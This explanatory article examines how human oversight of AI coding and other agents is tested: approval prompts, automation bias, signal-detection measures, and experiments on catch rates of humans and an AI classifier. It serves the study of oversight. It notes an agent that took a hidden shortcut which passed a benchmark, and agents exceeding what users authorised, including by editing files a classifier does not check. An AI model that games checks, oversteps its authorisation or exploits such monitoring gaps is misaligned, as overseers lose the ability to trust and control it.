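# Testing Human Oversight of AI Agents: Oversight Quality, Automation Bias and Handoff Failures

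## How people supervise AI agents, and why the supervision needs testing

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system, usually while it runs, and stepping in when it goes wrong. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define its purpose as bringing risks down far enough in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Appointing a person does not guarantee that the risks come down, so the person and the system need to be tested together to find out whether they do.

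That test has become more urgent because AI systems now act. A chatbot's user decides what to do with its answer, but an AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions along the way, such as running commands or sending messages. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how agents are usually built. A large language model interprets the request and writes a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan with tools and connected services. People who give a job to an agent therefore also let it decide how to do the job. Mistakes can occur when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the action layer turns the plan into actions.

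Agents that write software have spread quickly. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. It also reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### One bug fix, from start to finish

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer uses two vouchers, and a programmer passes the bug report to a coding agent. GitHub says its agent, Copilot, handles such a task by researching the project's code, making a plan, changing the code on a branch (a working copy separate from the main version) and producing a diff, a line-by-line list of the changes. The programmer is the overseer, the person whose job is to approve, watch, review or correct the agent's work. How much of this the programmer can do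 depends largely on settings.

People can start supervising an agent before it does anything, by setting limits that apply even when nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on its Codex agent. A sandbox limits what the agent is technically able to touch, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a programmer's own machine can change files only in the project folder and has no network access. Under those settings, the agent could rewrite the voucher code and run the shop's tests, but it would have to ask before downloading a new software library.

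The programmer can also ask to see a plan first. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent reads files and proposes changes, but normally can't make edits until the programmer approves. The programmer can send the plan back or rewrite it in a text editor. When approving the plan, the programmer also chooses how closely to supervise the rest of the job. One option lets the agent continue without routine interruptions, while another has the programmer check every edit.

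Programmers can check an AI agent's work step by step through approval prompts, which pause the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. But Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, where a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. OpenAI still sends approval requests to the user by default, but offers a reviewer agent as an alternative.

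The programmer can watch the agent work. GitHub shows a log of Copilot's reasoning and tool use, and lets the user send a correction mid-task. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot acts on the correction only after it finishes its current tool call, the single operation under way. A programmer who spots a bad command just as it starts is therefore too late to correct it. Stopping the session ends the run, but any changes the agent has already pushed to the shared project stay there. Reading the log also takes work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

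When the agent finishes, the programmer reviews a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. Some projects require approvals, but that requirement alone does not ensure a careful review.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* sets out a rule that the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count, so somebody else must approve it as well. Both reviewers are looking for silent defects, which are errors in finished work that no failed check or warning reveals. For example, an agent's fix might produce the right total when a customer uses two vouchers but the wrong refund when the customer returns one item, and every check will still pass if nobody wrote a test for refunds.

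A programmer who dislikes the result can take over by pushing changes to the agent's branch or by resuming the session in a terminal with its history intact. Changes to code can also be undone, unlike an email already sent to customers. OpenAI advises users to save versions often so that they can roll back in small steps.

### How supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the programmer merges the voucher fix because the agent reports success, although the total on the test page is still wrong. Complacency is monitoring a system less because it has usually worked. For example, after thirty good fixes, the programmer stops opening the diffs.

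Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or warning they see repeatedly, as when a programmer presses "yes" to the fortieth prompt of the afternoon without reading the command. Repetition alone is enough to cause it, so it can set in even with a new agent that has no record to trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

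A handoff is any transfer of control over a task between an agent and a person, in either direction. In an escalation, the agent starts the handoff by asking for a decision or for help, as when it stops halfway through the fix and asks the programmer which voucher the shop should apply first. In a takeover, the person takes control of a task the system was doing. Either kind of handoff can fail because whoever receives the task does not know what has already happened to it.

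### Bainbridge and the flight simulators

These problems are older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described them in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator monitors the machine and takes over when it fails, but automation removes the practice that both jobs need.

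Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one after taking over, when something is wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Operators who only monitor also lose track of the current situation. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must respond quickly to a fault has to act on very little information.

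Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Also, if designers brought in a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Someone monitoring the computer can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, using the same human judgement that the designers had found inadequate. Bainbridge concluded, as a last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

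Some parts of the argument apply to software better than others. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and saw the hard problem as processes that someone must stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight. A programmer can usually stop a coding agent that is working on its own branch and spend an hour reading. An agent halfway through moving a live customer database is more like the aircraft, because someone may have to stabilise the process rather than just stop it.

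In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with the US space agency NASA, used flight simulations to study the same problem and distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to report it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka and Mosier counted both as automation bias. The narrower definition above includes only commission errors, and omission errors are closer to complacency.

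In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

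The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Anyone who compared only the totals would have recommended the aid without seeing how badly students did when it failed.

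Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error during training reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the normal training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. A second reviewer of finished code has more time than a co-pilot in a simulator and may well do better, which is a reason to measure the benefit before relying on it.

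Students taking part for course credit are a weak stand-in for professionals, so studies of pilots matter. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised "glass-cockpit" aircraft through scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present, which suggests that asking overseers afterwards what they saw is a poor way to test oversight.

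### Why a score for the model is not enough

Developers usually judge an agent by a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* criticises current benchmarks for measuring little beyond how accurately agents complete tasks on their own. Such tests leave out the overseer or hold the overseer's behaviour fixed, for instance by approving every action automatically, so they cannot show whether a real person would have caught the agent's failures.

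The person's role can also vary while the model stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a decision that developers make separately from capability, and names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The programmer with the voucher bug could hold any of these roles with the same model. The deployment, meaning the permissions, logs, screens and working rules around the model, determines what that programmer can see, stop and undo.

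Passi and Singh give four conditions for effective oversight: people must know what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. They find that builders favour intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

In one of their cases, from a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging the figures for each fly and then across the group. The agent used one fly as a proxy for all of them. By chance that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer passed the benchmark, and the team found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. Even a careful overseer who sees only the output file has little chance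 of catching such an error, but they might catch it with a readable record of the steps.

A better model does not necessarily improve supervision. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users relax and the remaining failures are harder to notice. Skitka's totals suggest that an improved agent may still be worth having, but its benchmark score does not show how many of the remaining errors a person will stop.

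Some of the evidence on that question comes from experiments with seeded errors (faults that testers plant so they know what the overseer should catch), randomised trials with professionals, and trial handoffs. The rest comes from ordinary use, as documented in usage records, interviews, incident files and legal records.

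## What to measure: the theory of oversight quality

An overseer's decision about an agent's action has four possible outcomes, because the action is either harmful or harmless and the overseer either refuses or allows it.

| | Overseer refuses | Overseer allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Catch | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the overseer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer refuses. A test needs both figures, because an overseer can reach a catch rate of 100% by refusing everything. The same two rates apply to reviews of finished work, with faulty and sound changes in place of harmful and harmless actions.

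Testers have to decide which actions belong in the top row. That is easy for a command that wipes a customer database, but other cases depend on the standard they use. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, and point out that testers must first choose a standard of fairness. Two testers who choose different standards could calculate different catch rates for the same overseer.

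Noticing an error is different from stopping it. In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues list detecting wrong outputs and overriding them as separate things to evaluate. The catch rate includes only errors the overseer stops or corrects, so testers who want to know why an error got through should also record whether the overseer noticed it.

### Two overseers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. Two overseers, Asha and Ben, each see every request and refuse 30.

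| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused, out of 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 980 | 14 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 98.2% | 95.4% |

An approval rate alone is not evidence of good or bad oversight. A manager who looked only at approval rates could not tell Ben and Asha apart, although Ben let through 18 harmful actions and Asha let through four.

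Overall accuracy is not a much better measure. Someone who allowed all 1,000 requests without reading them would be right 98% of the time, more often than Ben and nearly as often as Asha. How confident or busy an overseer seems is also a poor guide. Even the catch rate is only a rough estimate when it is based on 20 harmful actions.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Asha and Ben differ in how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Overseers can also differ in how suspicious they must be before they refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two differences. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose using it for oversight, with the system's errors as the signal.

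In the simplest version of the theory, each action makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. Harmful actions cause more suspicion on average, but some look routine, and some harmless actions look alarming. The suspicion levels for harmful and harmless actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The overseer refuses any action whose suspicion level is above a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

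d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For Asha, d′ = 0.84 − (−2.19), or about 3.0. For Ben, d′ = −1.28 − (−1.90), or about 0.6. An overseer who cannot tell harmful from harmless at all has a d′ of 0, whatever their approval rate.

The response criterion, written c, gives the position of the threshold:

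c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of 0 puts the threshold midway between the curves, and a positive criterion means that the overseer is reluctant to refuse. Asha's criterion is about 0.7 and Ben's is about 1.6. If Asha became as reluctant as Ben but stayed just as good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, she would catch about nine of the 20 harmful actions and refuse about one harmless action. If she moved her threshold to the midpoint, she would catch about 19 harmful actions but refuse about 64 harmless ones.

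When a company tries to improve oversight, a clearer display of what a command will do may raise sensitivity, while a memo telling people to be careful may only move the criterion. Both can raise the catch rate, but the memo also increases false alarms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance miss such shifts when they report only accuracy and agreement with the system. Two designs can produce equal accuracy while leading people to make different kinds of error.

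The best criterion depends on how common harm is and what each mistake costs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard rule from signal detection theory. If correct decisions cost nothing, it comes to this:

β = (harmless actions ÷ harmful actions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the action is harmful than if it is harmless before the overseer should refuse. In the example there are 49 harmless actions for every harmful one. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best threshold is the midpoint. Asha's actual threshold corresponds to a β of about 7.7, which would be right if a miss were only about six times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold may suit an agent editing a draft web page, but it is far too lenient for one with access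 to customer records.

### Measuring automation bias

Testers can measure automation bias as a difference between two error rates on the same cases:

automation bias = share of wrong decisions with wrong advice − share of wrong decisions with no advice

Estimating the harm done by automated advice requires subtracting the error rate without it, because people also make mistakes on their own. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire. 75% of those pilots did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. The difference of 50 percentage points is a better estimate of the harm than the 75% who followed the advice.

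A system can cause automation bias and still be worth using, like the aid in Skitka's experiment with students. Suppose reviewers make wrong decisions in 25% of cases without advice, 45% with wrong advice and 10% with right advice. Their automation bias is 20 percentage points. But if the advice is right 90% of the time, and the cases are otherwise equally hard, their error rate with advice is 13.5%. They would be better off without the system only if more than about 43% of its advice were wrong.

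### Two ratios of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Many researchers have measured it by counting how often people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this count includes people who would have given the same answer without the advice. They have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their decision.

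They leave out cases where the first decision and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

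Suppose a programmer judges whether each of 50 code changes is safe to merge, and then sees an AI reviewer's verdict. They disagree on 20 changes. The AI reviewer is right on 12 of these, and the programmer switches to its verdict on nine of the 12, so relative AI reliance is 75%. The programmer is right on the other eight but keeps the original judgment on only two, so relative self-reliance is 25%. When they disagree, the programmer switches 75% of the time, whether the AI reviewer is right or wrong.

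Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that half of the AI advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, while another also saw highlighting on the words that influenced it. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

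Without highlighting, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds in general, and could barely tell good advice from bad. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, so people told them apart somewhat better, but still poorly. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high self-reliance differently, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

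Other experiments show why testers should keep the ratios separate. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining AI advice. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and this rate, not the overall gain, is what matters for an overseer whose job is to catch the system's mistakes.

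### What to compare

The ratios measure how people respond to advice, but a company also needs to know whether adding a person to the system, or the system to a person, improves the result. Every test therefore needs results on comparable cases for the person alone, the system alone, and both together.

Suppose the programmer with 50 code changes and the AI reviewer agreed on 30 of them and were right about 26 of those. The programmer alone was right on 34 changes (68%), the AI reviewer alone on 38 (76%), and the two together on 37 (74%). A test without the system-alone result would show that AI advice raised the programmer's accuracy by six points, but not that the pair did two points worse than the AI reviewer alone. If the programmer had held firm in six of the eight disagreements where the AI reviewer was wrong, instead of two, the pair would have scored 82%.

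Schemmer and colleagues say that reliance on an AI system is appropriate only when the person and the system perform better together than either does alone, a standard that human-AI teams often fail to meet. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) offers two easier standards. Oversight might count as successful if the person and the system together perform better than the system alone, or if they perform no worse than the person alone.

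Their experiment shows how much these standards can differ. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

In the first block, participants averaged 81% with the AI's help, below the 90% the AI would have scored alone. As the AI got worse, participants scored higher than it did but lower than people working without help, so they passed the test of beating the system but failed the other test. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, and accuracy with its help fell to 58%. Only 12.5% of participants said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the decline.

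The experiment also raises a problem for the two ratios, which require people to decide before they see the advice. Half of the participants did this, and the rest saw the advice first. In the last block, those who decided first scored 52% after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for the others. Asking for a first decision may therefore change the behaviour that testers want to measure. This is only tentative evidence, because each group had 24 people and the order of blocks was fixed, but testers could include a group that works in the normal way to check for this.

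For a coding agent, the "person alone" condition is a programmer who fixes the bug by hand. The "system alone" condition is the agent running with every approval prompt accepted automatically. The comparison should also include time. If Asha and Ben each spend ten seconds on a request, each spends almost three hours on the 1,000 requests. That is about ten minutes for each harmful action Asha stops, and 83 minutes for each one Ben stops.

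### When is it a mistake to defer?

These measures all count following wrong advice as an error, even though a sensible person will sometimes follow it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains in signal detection terms that someone working with a warning system should have a lower threshold for refusing when the system raises an alarm than when it stays silent.

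Suppose a warning system is as accurate as Asha. It flags 30 of the 1,000 actions, and 16 of those are harmful. Of the 970 it does not flag, only four are harmful, or about one in 240. A person whose own evidence is independent of the system's should refuse a flagged action on slight suspicion but an unflagged one only on strong evidence. This person will sometimes allow a harmful action that the system missed, even though it looked odd. That counts as automation bias when bias is measured as a difference in error rates, even though the person followed the best available strategy.

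How far this argument applies depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise. If all the errors are random and the system is more accurate than the person, the person should always follow it. If some are systematic, deciding case by case whether to follow the system can be more accurate than either the person or the system alone.

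Jovchevski and colleagues approach the dispute through two philosophical views of bias. One treats a bias as a neutral shortcut for deciding under uncertainty, which may be indispensable. The other treats it as a systematic departure from a genuine standard of good reasoning or conduct. Researchers who study automation bias are similarly divided. Some explain automation bias as a way to save mental effort, while others blame excessive trust in the machine.

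The philosophers separate two forms of automation bias that Skitka and Mosier's definition of a commission error had combined. In the weak form, people do not look at readily accessible evidence against the system, as when a programmer merges an agent's fix without opening a failed test report. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway, as when the programmer reads the report but still merges the fix because the agent says all is well. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when no contrary evidence is available shows neither form.

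They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They therefore argue that if analysts had no real time to check, mistaken killings linked to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to list potential targets, count as wrongful use or misuse of the system rather than automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence. They object to the strong form because, they argue, people who defer in this way give up their own agency and, in high-stakes work, fail in a duty to exercise human judgement. This objection could hold even where deference produces more right answers, but someone who thinks the only duty is to get the best result will not accept it.

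The negligence charge is easier to settle with numbers, because checking takes time. Suppose a check takes five minutes and would reliably reveal a mistake, the agent is wrong once in 100 times, and a mistake takes an hour to repair. Each five-minute check would save an average of 36 seconds of repair, so it makes sense not to check. If a mistake takes 100 hours to repair, each check saves an average of one hour, and skipping it is careless.

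Deference can be rational for the overseer and still make oversight worthless. An overseer who always follows a system that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but will have a catch rate of zero. If that is the best the overseer can do, the company is paying for oversight that catches nothing. If the overseer could have recognised some of the errors, always following the system was a mistake. Testers can find out which is the case by seeding errors, provided that the overseer can reach the evidence against each one and the testers record whether the overseer opened it.

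Tests should also count the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people sometimes reject advice from systems that outperform them, especially after seeing those systems fail. In the measures above, this appears as a high false-alarm rate or low relative AI reliance.

### Choosing which cases a person should see

If people improve some decisions and worsen others, a designer can send them only the cases where they help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a method for choosing those cases when each has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a statement is true.

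An AI system gives each statement a probability x of being true. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% are true. If the system decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 90% when x is 0.9 and 50% when x is 0.5.

Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right when they see x and can also investigate for themselves. The designer automates a case if V(x) is lower than the system's own accuracy, max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise sends it to a person. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the system, because they could always copy its answer. In this model, automation therefore improves accuracy only because real people use the advice badly.

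The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If so, designers can measure V once, by showing people the probabilities, and then predict how other designs would perform. V already includes the effects of overconfidence, distrust and reduced effort, so designers do not need a theory of why people respond as they do.

Designers can also use V to decide how much to tell people. If V is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards, people do best when they see the exact probability. But a confident prediction may make people work so much less that V is no longer convex, and then it can be better to hide some of the information.

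The economists tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, after seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% GPT-4o would have scored alone.

The totals were similar, but the results differed greatly depending on GPT-4o's confidence. When it gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it was completely unsure.

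In September 2024 the researchers tested five designs on a new group of participants. The table also includes GPT-4o alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI help | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
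| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases; people see the probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases; people decide the rest without case-by-case help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The predictions from the July data were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result for every design. Dividing the cases between people and GPT-4o was more accurate than having people decide everything, and took less than half the time. Showing people the probability on the cases they received made no clear difference, so almost all of the gain came from dividing the work.

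Reduced effort was not the main reason that amateur fact-checkers did worse than a confident GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the available information would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have achieved 1.7 of those points, and correcting their neglect of the AI's information only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so a remedy that works for amateurs may not work for professionals.

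With better AI, the best design leaves fewer decisions to people. Using the 2024 measurements of V, the economists calculated the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gets 86.4% of the statements right on its own with web search. The best design would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

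Designers cannot apply these cut-offs directly to an agent's actions, because the cut-offs weight both kinds of error equally. If an action has a 2% chance of being harmful, approving it automatically is right 98% of the time, and a person would struggle to be more accurate. But if the harm would take 1,000 minutes to repair, automatic approval leads to an average of 20 minutes of repair work, and a one-minute check that catches 80% of harmful actions would save 16 of those minutes. Agarwal and colleagues allow designers to replace accuracy with another goal if they can measure how people perform on it.

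The fact-checkers also had their own sources. Without AI help, their judgements correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's. An overseer who reads only the agent's summary has much less independent information and may repeat the agent's mistakes. Designers should therefore measure V with the same logs, files and time limits that overseers will have at work.

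## Experiments on approving and watching an agent's actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command when a coding agent asks to run it. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

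Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tried the commands on the classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Habituation could explain why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. It is less likely that the later commands were harder to judge, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session was.

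### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

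If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about half a percentage point.

A second check is useful if it catches what the first one misses. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%). If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

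The result also depends on whether the classifier or a person has the final say, because a person can undo much of what an AI reviewer achieves. If the classifier had only flagged commands and left the decision to testers, and testers had treated flagged commands as they treated the rest, they would have stopped just 137 of the 1,053. People might look harder at a command, though, when they know that a classifier has flagged it.

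Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this arrangement. 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. For one group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the user for approval, including all seven that overreached. People approved those seven 46% of the time. The prompts described each action neutrally and did not warn that anything was wrong.

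The 5% figure probably underestimates what a programmer could add on their own project. In an earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history. The programmer who gave that instruction knows what they meant, but a hired tester in a practice environment has much less information for judging what the user agreed to.

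### How far to trust the two figures

The testers had little to lose, since a command that wiped files would not have touched their own work, and some may have thought a practice environment was safe to damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The testers' level of expertise is also unclear, because the article calls them "professional testers" while Anthropic's chart calls them "developers".

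Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a result that favoured the classifier. The gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for small design flaws to explain. But the article does not include the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that testers refused, so readers cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity (d′). If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in everyday work, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused harmless prompts as often as harmful ones, 13.6% of the time, their d′ would be 0.

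Catch rates were much higher in other tests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a programmer's browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

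| Test | People | Harmful share of requests | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One request per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, person approves every action | 34 participants | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev game | Over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

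One likely reason for the difference is that harmful requests were common in the other three tests, which justifies refusing on weaker suspicion. The volunteers who saw the short prompt had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3. People with the same sensitivity who refused only about 0.9% of harmless requests would catch just 13.6% of harmful ones. Anthropic's testers may therefore have been equally able to recognise danger but expected it much less.

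Harmful requests are presumably rare in everyday work too, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in that respect. Catch rates of 45% to 66% probably overstate how many harmful requests people would catch at work.

The classifier's 89% also depends on which commands it has to judge. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This was partly because agents could do the same damage by editing project files, which the classifier does not check. Anthropic still recommends that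 people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a prompt needs to show

The browser game gives some idea of which dangers people recognise. Players approve or refuse as many commands as they can in 60 seconds, and its programmer has recorded more than 409,000 decisions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that opened files outside the project, such as saved passwords for cloud services.

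The command that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log showed the script just above the prompt. They also refused the harmless `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although programmers often use it to clear out old build files. Players seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked.

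About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by refusing many commands. Another 7% of players approved every prompt.

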